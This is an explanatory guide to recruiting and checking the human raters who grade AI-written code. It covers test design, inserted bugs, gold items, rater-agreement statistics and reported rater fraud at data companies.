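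An employer can check its quiz by giving the grading test to some of the people who fail the quiz. Testing 30 of them at £15 each would cost £450. If ten pass, the quiz is excluding good graders. If none pass, the quiz is probably excluding few good graders, though as many as 10% of the people who fail it could still be able to pass the grading test.

### Choosing the code

The sample code should come from the models that raters will grade, or from models about as good, because a candidate who spots an old model's blunders may miss a newer one's mistakes. The employer can collect many answers and look for those that pass a few obvious tests but fail a larger set, because these contain the kind of fault that a hasty grader overlooks.

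The test also needs correct programs that look odd, or candidates could do well by rejecting anything unfamiliar. Take the invented request "Write a Python function that removes repeated words from a list and keeps the rest in their original order." This answer is correct:

```python
def unique(words):
    return list(dict.fromkeys(words))
```

It builds a dictionary, which holds each word only once and keeps the words in the order they arrived. The next answer looks more conventional but is wrong:

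```python
def unique(words):
    """Remove repeated words and keep the original order."""
    result = []
    for word in words:
        # Skip the word if it is already there
        if not result or word != result[-1]:
            result.append(word)
    return result
```

A sample grading task might ask candidates to judge AI-written code that is supposed to remove repeated words from a list. The code compares each word only with the last one it kept, so it works on "tea, tea, cake" but wrongly keeps all three words in "tea, cake, tea". A candidate who tests only the first list will accept the code.

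About half the programs should be faulty, so that someone who approves everything scores no better than by guessing.

Some items will be useless. Moraru and colleagues wrote 56 quiz questions and chose eight, partly by checking whether people who answered a question correctly also did well overall. An employer can check grading items the same way, but needs many people to try each one. In the quiz pilot, 60 people answered 16 questions each, so only about 17 saw any given question, and for three of the eight chosen questions, the correlation with the total score could have been due to chance.

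### Establishing the correct grade

One failing input proves a program wrong if the request allows that input. Kaufman and colleagues used the same rule for their assertions. Correctness is harder to establish, since a program can pass a thousand tests and fail the next. The employer can compare the program's output with a trusted solution's on many random inputs, and then have at least two experts review the code independently. If the experts still disagree after discussing it, the employer should drop the item.

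Even published material contains doubtful cases. Three of the researchers in that study independently reviewed every item, and the team removed 3 of 29 functions because the original benchmark was ambiguous.

Experts need more information to grade changes to whole projects. The annotators for *SWE-Cycle* (2026), a benchmark of AI coding agents, checked an AI judge's verdicts against the problem description, a reference solution, the agent's change and the logs from running it. A second researcher rechecked 48 cases without seeing the earlier decisions and found one error. Because the sample was small, the true error rate could be as high as 11%.

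Wrong grades in the answer key mainly hurt good candidates. On a test of 20 items with a pass mark of 16, a candidate who is right 85% of the time has an 83% chance of passing. If two of the 20 grades in the key are reversed, that chance falls to 55%. For a candidate who is right 65% of the time, it falls only from 12% to 7%. When several strong candidates disagree with the key on the same item, the employer should recheck the key before counting the item against them.

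### Inserting faults on purpose

If there are too few natural bugs, a programmer can add some. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI did this to train and test an AI code critic. Contractors edited ChatGPT's answers to introduce subtle bugs, then described each bug as if they had found it in a review. OpenAI also asked them to check that an AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts.

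The method suits a grading test, although OpenAI did not use these bugs to select raters. The person who inserted a bug knows where it is, and the description of the bug can serve as a marking guide. Checking test items against an AI critic also makes it harder for candidates to cheat with a chatbot, provided the employer repeats the check with current models.

McAleese and colleagues found that inserted bugs were harder for people to catch, and more severe on average, than natural bugs that raters had already noticed in ChatGPT's answers. But those natural bugs are probably easier to catch than most, because someone had already caught them. A test should include both inserted and natural bugs.

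The people who insert the bugs shouldn't be the only ones marking the candidates' answers, because the contractors tended to rate their own descriptions of bugs more highly than independent raters did.

### When the key is a matter of taste

If the answer key includes judgements that nobody can prove, such as that one variable name is nicer than another, a high score may mean only that the candidate shares the taste of whoever wrote the key.

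OpenAI met this problem when raters compared text, before it had them compare much code. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), researchers gave the data company Scale AI about 100 example comparisons. They acknowledged that their questions had no unambiguous right answer, especially when two texts were similar, and that low agreement made quality control harder. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), raters agreed with researchers on 77% of comparisons between summaries, and researchers agreed with one another on 73%. A test that required 80% agreement with one researcher would therefore have failed many of the other researchers.

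*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on a forerunner of ChatGPT, describes a selection test for candidates. They flagged sensitive text and ranked AI answers, and the researchers looked for roughly 75% agreement with their own labels and rankings. Candidates also wrote replies to sensitive requests, for which the researchers wanted an average score of about 6 out of 7. The test was a reasonable way to find people who would apply OpenAI's judgement, but it couldn't show that the judgement was right.

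The employer should score items whose answers can be proved separately and base the pass mark on them. The answer key should cover style only where the employer has a rule for it. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a large collection of human comparisons for which the chipmaker NVIDIA asked code raters to consider whether the code had enough comments. Under such a rule, the median function with comments gains a point for style. The employer has to decide before the test whether that point can outweigh the function's reordering of the caller's list, and tell candidates what it decided.

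The employer should score which answer a candidate chooses and ignore how strongly the candidate prefers it. NVIDIA's code raters, supplied by Scale AI, often chose "better", while another company's raters of non-English text more often chose "slightly better". The researchers suggest that the companies may have trained their raters differently, or that the second group had easier requests.

Candidates should also recognise when a question has no good answer. The qualification test for *QuALITY* (2021), a reading benchmark, included 2 deliberately ambiguous questions out of 10, and candidates had to identify at least one. Of 148 people, 45 met all the requirements. A code test could include a request that two programmers would reasonably interpret differently, with "unclear request" as a possible grade.

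### Rules, training and practice

Before the test, candidates need written rules for cases where careful people would otherwise disagree. The rules should cover, for instance, whether a program fails if it mishandles an empty list that the request never mentioned, and whether two correct answers tie when one is much slower. Without such rules, the employer will reject people for guessing its policy wrong.

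Candidates can then grade a few practice items and read an explanation of each correct grade. In *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026), three engineers had two hours of training before comparing pairs of evaluation plans and their accompanying code. The training included five practice items and a calibration round, in which raters compare their grades and agree on how to apply the rules.

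The employer should explain the answers to practice items only. If it also explains the test items, candidates can pass the answers on, and it will have to replace items that took experts hours to prepare. Candidates who fail should learn their score and perhaps the general area in which they did badly. The employer can later use any items it kept back to check raters on the job.

*WebTestBench* (2026) combines training and testing. Its crowdworkers studied a guide and annotated three sample web applications, and the researchers kept the workers whose annotations were accurate and consistent. Combining them saves time, but a candidate who misunderstands the guide gets no practice before being assessed.

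### How many items to use

Luck matters a great deal in a short test. If a candidate grades each item correctly with probability *p*, and the items are independent, the chance of exactly *k* correct grades out of *n* is:

C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. The chance of passing is the sum of the results for every score from the pass mark up. The table assumes correct-or-incorrect items that take two and a quarter minutes each, about the average time Kaufman and colleagues' participants spent on a question.

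| Items | Pass mark | Paid time | Passes if right 85% of the time | Passes if right 65% of the time | Passes by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 7 min | 61% | 27% | 13% |
| 10 | 9 | 23 min | 54% | 9% | 1% |
| 20 | 16 | 45 min | 83% | 12% | 0.6% |
| 40 | 32 | 90 min | 86% | 3% | under 0.1% |

The ten-item test rejects most weak candidates but also nearly half of the strong ones. It resembles a test in *Trust or Escalate* (2024), which required people to score above 80% before they could compare chatbot answers.

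Suppose 90 people take the test, 50 strong candidates who are right 85% of the time and 40 weak ones who are right 65% of the time. At £20 an hour, the 20-item test costs £1,350 and admits about 41 strong candidates and 5 weak ones. The 40-item test costs £2,700 and admits about 43 strong candidates and 1 weak one. The longer test therefore keeps out three or four more weak raters for an extra £1,350, or nearly £400 each, which is roughly what two tasks on Project Marlin paid. It is worth the extra money for a project that lasts weeks, but probably not for one that lasts an afternoon.

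A cheaper option is to extend the test only for borderline candidates. Everyone grades 20 items. Those with 18 or more right pass, those with 13 or fewer fail, and the rest grade another 20 and need 32 out of 40 overall to pass. This admits 87% of the strong candidates and 4% of the weak ones, almost the same as giving everyone 40 items. Only about half the candidates take the second part, so it adds about £670 instead of £1,350.

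These calculations treat all items as equally hard, but a pass mark of 16 out of 20 could be far too high for difficult items. Participants in Kaufman and colleagues' study averaged about 61% across equal numbers of correct and incorrect assertions. Someone with that accuracy would reach 16 out of 20 only about 6% of the time. The employer should therefore give the test to several programmers whose grading it already trusts, and set the pass mark a little below their usual scores.

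An extremely high pass mark can reject even accurate candidates. *RiskCueBench* (2026), a video benchmark, required more than 98% agreement with experts across 50 videos. If each video had one label, a candidate would need to get all 50 right, and someone who is right 99% of the time would fail about four times in ten.

Realistic grading often takes much longer than two minutes. Contractors in the study by McAleese and colleagues took about 50 minutes to review a typical answer. A test with twenty such answers would take nearly 17 hours and cost £333 per candidate.

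The employer can tell candidates apart with fewer items by asking them to name the fault in the worse answer. Suppose candidates comparing two answers either know which is better or guess. Someone who is right 85% of the time then knows 70% of the answers, and someone who is right 65% of the time knows 30%. If each pair contains one faulty answer and only a correctly named fault counts, guessing no longer helps. With ten pairs and a pass mark of six, the stronger candidate passes 85% of the time and the weaker one 5%. This separates them better than 20 items that don't ask for the fault, though somebody has to mark the explanations. Real mistakes aren't all guesses, so the gain may be smaller in practice.

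### What AI developers have published

AI developers disclose little about how they select people to grade code. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers reveal about their training data and values, found that OpenAI described its selection process in the 2022 paper but gave no further information for GPT-4 and later work.

OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) tests AI on professional work in many occupations. The experts who wrote its tasks needed at least four years' experience and had to pass a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz. However, this screening was for people creating tasks, and taking a quiz is different from grading sample work.

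NVIDIA required its code raters to have work experience in software engineering. Wang and colleagues credit strict recruitment, among other things, for the raters' high agreement, with a weighted kappa of 0.90 on code. But they kept only the three most similar grades for each pair and dropped pairs on which even those differed widely. This filtering would raise agreement among any raters, so the high kappa doesn't show that the experience requirement worked.

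*ORCA* (2026) describes the most complete recent screening procedure for a code benchmark. Its annotators translated data science code from one language or library to another. Candidates took a multiple-choice quiz, and those who passed attended a practical tutorial. They then translated sample code, wrote hidden tests for it and explained their reasoning, and senior reviewers spot-checked the results. The description gives no pass mark or pass rate, so another employer can copy the steps but can't judge how well they worked.

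In *Enhancing Neural Code Representation with Additional Context* (2025), annotators rated summaries of Java code. In a smaller trial before the main study, two of them independently rated ten snippets, and two supervisors reviewed the results.

Other papers describe their graders' qualifications but mention no test. *SWE-Cycle* used three full-time annotators with computing degrees and over two years of Python experience. *ComUICoder* (2026) had five people compare AI-built web pages. They had similar degrees and over two years of professional web development experience, and had to read the guidelines first. *LMR-BENCH* (2025), a benchmark on reproducing research code, chose experts based on their doctorates, publications and reviewing experience. Some of these teams may have tested people without reporting it.

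When a data company vets the raters, the employer may not know what the test contained. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), which covers office work rather than code, reports that its suppliers used skill assessments and interviews led by recruiters or AI. An employer that buys code grading from such a company can still ask the raters to take the employer's own 20-item test before the contract starts.

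## Checking raters after they are admitted

A good score on 20 test items shows only how a person graded for 45 minutes when a job depended on it. Over the next few weeks, that person may get bored, start copying a chatbot's verdicts or give the account to someone else. The test answers may also reach later candidates, allowing some who can't grade to pass.

### What a cheat stands to gain and lose

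Lying in a screening survey may gain someone 35 pence. Grading code for 20 hours a week at £20 an hour pays £1,600 in four weeks, more than 4,500 times as much. Skilled AI training can pay far better than that. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) gives rates of $150 an hour and above, and Bloomberg Law's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) mentions hundreds of dollars an hour in some cases. With that much to gain, a cheat can afford to buy an account or pay an expert to take the entry test.

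Paying per item also rewards speed. Suppose the employer pays 75 pence per grade. A careful rater who takes two and a quarter minutes per grade earns £20 an hour, and needs 15 hours to earn £300 from the first 400 grades. Someone who clicks at random every ten seconds earns the same amount in a little over an hour.

But a rater with weeks of work ahead has something to lose. Suppose the project lasts 80 hours and the rater's next best job pays £12 an hour. Clicking through the first 400 grades frees almost 14 hours, in which the rater could earn about £167 at the other job. If the employer then removes the rater, the rater loses £520, because the remaining 65 hours would have paid £8 an hour more than the other job. Cheating doesn't pay if the employer catches at least a third of those who try it. The threat of removal has very little effect if the project might end after the first 15 hours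 anyway.

### What has happened at data companies

Scale AI, one of the largest data companies, had serious trouble with Bulba Experts, a programme that was supposed to have experts train Google's AI systems, according to documents that Inc. magazine reported on in June 2025. According to Landymore's retelling in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, contributors spent 11 months from March 2023 submitting gibberish, false information and reasoning written by ChatGPT. A former manager said that clients required certain degrees but nobody verified them. Former contractors said that many cheats still got paid and that some, after being caught, came back by using a VPN to hide their location. Scale replied that the story was full of inaccuracies and that it had safeguards to remove spam before anything reached customers.

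Other people sell access to accounts. For AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, reporters posed as a Spanish resident and met someone with a Kenyan phone number who wanted to use the resident's identity. He began opening an account on Scale's platform Outlier, using a Spanish phone number and an internet connection that appeared to be in a Spanish home. The reporters stopped when Outlier asked for a photo ID. In a second test, they offered 40% of an account's earnings to anyone who would do the work. One applicant said he already worked on a Canadian's account for 50%.

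These sellers aren't reliable witnesses. Another took $100 from the reporters for an account and never delivered it. But Briefly's *AI training is booming* quotes a Business Insider investigation that found at least 100 Facebook groups selling real or fake accounts. The large companies ban the practice. Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that every contributor has to pass an identity check and that it investigates and closes suspicious accounts.

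Raters also hand the work to AI. Futurism reports that a spokeswoman for Mercor, another data company, said the company had caught some contractors using AI to rate AI outputs. According to *The Secret Life of Data Labelers*, workers in private WhatsApp groups teach one another how to do this, how to disguise their location, and how to keep spare accounts in case they lose one.

These reports show that every kind of cheating an employer might worry about has happened at companies with large budgets for preventing it. But none of them shows what share of grades is fraudulent, and most of the work they describe is not code grading.

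Workers have also complained about how platforms end their work. AFP (2025) reports that Kenyan workers for Remotasks, another Scale platform, say it cut off their access in March 2024 without paying what it owed them. The company said that it had closed accounts for breaking its rules and had paid for all completed tasks. 凤凰网's Chinese feature *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is to teach AI to replace them", 2026) follows a writer who joined a Mercor project after an AI interview. The project paused two days after she started, and a few days later a supervisor told everyone that it was over. Workers on another Mercor project told Business Insider that its end took everyone by surprise. Mercor said it is open about the work being temporary.

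### Gold items and the first 400 grades

The most direct way to check raters' work is to mix in gold items, which the employer can make the same way as test items. If 5% of a rater's items are gold, the rater must grade 400 items to complete 20 gold ones. The table shows how many raters an employer would remove if it checked their results after 10 or 20 gold items.

| Rater's accuracy | Removed for 5 or fewer right out of 10 | Removed for 13 or fewer right out of 20 |
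|---|---|---|
| 50% (flips a coin) | 62% | 94% |
| 65% | 25% | 58% |
| 85% | 1% | 2% |

With a pass mark of 14 out of 20, about 6% of raters who answer by coin flip pass. The check is much weaker against raters with a little skill, since 42% of those who are right 65% of the time also pass.

The employer can get this result in under four hours instead of fifteen by making 20% of the first 100 items gold, which collects the same 20 gold grades. The share of gold items can then drop back to 5%.

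Removing raters who fail the gold items also removes some good raters. If 10 of 100 raters flip coins and the rest are right 85% of the time, the employer removes about nine coin-flippers and two good raters. If only two of the 100 flip coins, it removes about two of each. So the better the entry tests work, the more likely it is that a rater who fails the gold items was unlucky. As with attention checks, the chance of an unlucky failure also grows with each batch. A rater who is right 85% of the time has a 20% chance of failing at least one of ten such batches. Employers should therefore investigate a failed batch before removing the rater.

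Raters who compare notes can identify gold items. Only one or a few people see an ordinary pair, so if 30 members of a chat group have all seen the same pair, it is almost certainly gold. The employer needs enough gold items to retire each one after only a few people have seen it. Some gold items should be ones that current chatbots get wrong, because otherwise a rater who copies a chatbot will do well on all of them.

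Of the 400 grades from a rater who fails, 380 are on ordinary items, and the employer has to decide what to do with them. A trusted rater can regrade 40 of them, spread over the whole period. A trusted rater who is right 85% of the time will agree with a coin-flipper on about 20 of the 40 and with an equally good rater on about 30. If the disagreements begin abruptly after 250 grades, someone else may have taken over the account, and the earlier grades may be fine.

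Grading all 380 items again costs £285 at 75 pence each. If several people graded each item, the employer can save money by regrading only the items whose result changes when the removed rater's grade is dropped. A ranking of AI models is easy to recalculate without the bad grades, but a model already trained on them may need training again. The employer should therefore keep a new rater's grades out of training until the rater has passed the first 20 gold items.

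### Other checks on continuing work

*Repeated items*, which a rater already graded in an earlier week, show whether the rater's standards have changed. They may also reveal that a different programmer has taken over the account, if the choice between the items in a pair depends on taste and the original rater's taste was consistent. Pairs with a clear right answer won't reveal this, because both programmers will choose that answer.

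*Time per item* is easiest to interpret by comparing raters with their own usual pace. Someone who usually takes two minutes and then starts taking 15 seconds has probably stopped reading. Slow raters are often careful, like those who caught incorrect assertions in the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues. Employers can also make raters rush. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* surveyed 160 data workers in the United States, and more than half of those who were given an estimated time per task said it was often too short to do the task accurately. The union has an interest in such findings, but an employer can easily check its own limits by timing a few trusted raters.

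Asking raters for *written reasons* for perhaps one grade in 20 makes it harder for them to click at random, and a reason that names a specific fault is easy to check. Written reasons are weak evidence that a rater didn't use AI, because a chatbot can write them, and contributors to Bulba Experts evidently knew this.

Identity checks show who owns an account but may not show who does the grading, because an owner who rents out an account can show their passport and then let someone else work. Repeating the check makes renting less convenient. A short video call about recent grades is a better test, since the person on the call has to understand the work.

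Heavier monitoring has drawbacks that an employer shouldn't ignore. Popular AI's *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (2026) describes an Outlier notice under which some projects screenshot the worker's screen about once a minute, which can capture private messages or other tabs. Workers may refuse, but then they can't do paid work on those projects. Outlier workers must also pass a biometric check to earn money, according to *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*, in which the privacy group noyb announced five complaints it filed with European regulators in October 2026. Scale called the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate" and said its practices prevent fraud and require consent, according to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform*.

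Stored records of these checks can leak. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre lists at least seven class actions against Mercor after a data breach that allegedly exposed recorded interviews, facial data and screenshots of workers' computers. An employer with 30 raters can avoid much of that risk by checking them on calls and keeping only a note of the result.

### Agreement between raters

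Gold items cover only a small part of the work. The employer can also give some ordinary items to two or more raters and check how often they agree. This doesn't require knowing the correct grades, but the employer has to pay for each of those items more than once.

Agreement is lower than one might expect even among good raters. Suppose two raters compare pairs in which each answer is equally likely to be the better one. If their accuracies are *a* and *b* and their mistakes are independent, they agree in this share of cases:

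ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

Suppose two raters judge pairs correctly with probabilities a and b, and their errors are independent. They would agree on half of all pairs by chance, so their Cohen's kappa is (2a − 1)(2b − 1). Two raters who are each right 85% of the time agree on 74.5% of pairs and have a kappa of 0.49, so an employer that demanded a kappa of 0.6 would reject both. A rater who guesses at random is much easier to recognise, because their expected kappa with every other rater is 0.

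Kappa can also be very low when nearly all the grades are the same. Suppose two raters each reject 5 of 100 programs, with no overlap. They agree on the other 90. But two people who each approve 95% of programs at random would agree on 90.5%, so kappa is slightly below zero. That result is fair if the question is whether the raters can find faulty programs, but it doesn't mean that they disagree about most of the programs.

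### Estimating the raters and the grades together

When several people grade the same items, a low score for one of them could mean that the others are wrong. In 1979 Alexander Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to deal with this, in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. Their own example was a group of anaesthetists who had assessed the same patients. If the employer knew the correct grades, it could count each rater's errors, and if it knew how often each rater errs, it could work out which grades are probably correct. The method starts with a guess and goes back and forth:

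1. Treat the majority's choice on each item as correct for now.
2. Count how often each rater matches those choices.
3. From these accuracies, calculate the chance that each choice is right.
4. Count again, giving each choice a weight equal to that chance, and repeat steps 3 and 4 until the numbers settle.

The full method estimates each rater's error rate separately for each correct grade, so it can distinguish a rater who approves faulty programs from one who rejects good ones. It also estimates how common each correct grade is. The following example omits both and uses a single accuracy for each rater. Ana, Ben and Cy have compared the same 50 pairs of answers, shown in random order.

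| Who disagreed with the other two | Pairs | Chance the majority is right after one round | When the numbers settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22 | 99% | 98% |
| Cy | 15 | 95% | 96% |
| Ben | 7 | 74% | 77% |
| Ana | 6 | 66% | 40% |

Ana matched the majority on 44 of the 50 pairs, Ben on 43 and Cy on 35, so their first estimated accuracies are 88%, 86% and 70%. Now take a pair on which Ana disagreed with the others. If Ben and Cy are right, Ana made a mistake and they didn't:

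0.12 × 0.86 × 0.70 = 0.072

If Ana is right, both of the others made a mistake:

0.88 × 0.14 × 0.30 = 0.037

The chance that the majority is right is therefore 0.072 / (0.072 + 0.037), or 66%. Counting again with these chances lowers the estimates to about 86% for Ana, 84% for Ben and 63% for Cy. After many more rounds they settle at 90%, 80% and 60%. By then, when Ben and Cy both disagree with Ana, her grade is more likely to be right than theirs, because Cy's vote adds very little to Ben's.

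The calculation assumes that the raters make their mistakes independently. Suppose instead that Ana is always right, while Ben and Cy always choose the answer with more comments, which is the worse answer in 20 of the 50 pairs. The majority is then wrong on those 20 pairs, so the first count gives Ben and Cy an accuracy of 100% and Ana 60%. Further rounds change nothing, because the calculation now treats Ben and Cy as always right, even when Ana disagrees with them. The employer would keep the two bad raters and might well remove the good one. The same thing would happen if Ben and Cy had copied the same chatbot.

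Adding gold items to the calculation may not fix this. Suppose the three raters also grade 20 gold pairs, and Ben and Cy get 8 of them wrong. If the employer just enters the correct grades for those 20 and runs the method on all 70 pairs, it still gives Ben and Cy a 94% chance of being right when Ana disagrees with them on an ordinary pair. This happens because the method counts their votes as two separate pieces of evidence when they are only one.

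It is safer to compare the method's estimates with each rater's score on gold items alone. Here Ana has 20 out of 20 and the others have 12 each, so something is clearly wrong. This comparison only works if the gold items include well-commented bad answers, because otherwise all three raters will have perfect scores. An expert could also look at a few of the pairs on which Ana disagreed with the other two, and would quickly see why.

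### When both raters are right

The method also assumes that every item has a single correct grade, which isn't always true in code grading. One rater may prefer a function that is fast on long lists, while another prefers one that is easier to read, and the request may not say which matters. Raters may also test different inputs and so see different behaviour, as happened on BigCodeArena.

If 60% of competent programmers prefer one style and 40% prefer another, an employer that removes every rater who disagrees with the majority will be left with raters who all agree. The employer will then believe that all programmers prefer the first style, and an AI system trained on the raters' grades will not reflect what the other 40% want.

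Before counting a disagreement against either rater, the employer should ask both for their reasons, because only errors should count towards removal. If one of them missed a fault, that is an error. If they understood the request differently, the instructions need another rule, or the item needs an "unclear" option. If they only have different preferences, the employer should record both grades.

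### Pay, feedback and appeal

If 5% of items are gold, a bonus for each correct gold item would have to be nearly £40 before careful work paid as well as clicking at random. Random clicking saves the rater about two minutes per item, worth 69 pence at £20 an hour. It also lowers accuracy from 85% to 50%, which costs the rater an average of 0.05 × 0.35 of a bonus per item.

Paying by the hour removes the reward for speed but gives raters a reason to work slowly, so the employer needs a realistic range of times for each kind of task. A modest bonus for accuracy over a month can reward care. A bonus for agreeing with other raters is a bad idea, because raters can earn it most easily by guessing what the others will choose or by all asking the same chatbot.

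The threat of removal is more credible when a project has a stated length than when it could end without warning. If the employer can't promise four weeks of work, it could promise a week's notice, or a completion payment to everyone in good standing when the project ends.

Honest raters also need feedback. In the Communications Workers of America's survey, 87% of respondents said they regularly got tasks they had not been adequately trained for, and undertrained raters make mistakes that look like carelessness. The employer can explain errors using gold items it has retired. For gold items still in use, it should report only an overall score after each batch, because instant feedback would reveal which items are gold.

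Some removals will be mistakes, as the calculation for gold items showed, so raters need a way to appeal. Popular AI reports that under Outlier's notice, automated detections can lead to suspension or withheld pay, and that in severe cases a single screenshot can be enough. A screenshot may show a chatbot the rater had open for something else. Someone at the company should look at the evidence and hear the rater's explanation before the decision is final.

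The employer can offer a rater who fails on accuracy a second set of 20 new items, to be graded on a video call. With the same pass mark of 14, a rater who is right 85% of the time fails both sets only about once in 2,000 cases. The second attempt raises the share of raters guessing at random who pass from 6% to 11%. Each retest costs £15 in pay plus the time of the person watching, which is cheap compared with recruiting a replacement at £58.

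A removal letter should give the rater the reason, such as "you preferred answers that did not run", without listing the items. It should also state what the employer will pay. Unless there is good evidence of fraud, that should be everything the rater has earned, since people may grade badly because of poor instructions or bad luck. The employer should keep the records private. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports that Scale had public Google Docs listing contractors' email addresses next to labels such as "cheating". Anyone listed by mistake would have had a hard time clearing their name.
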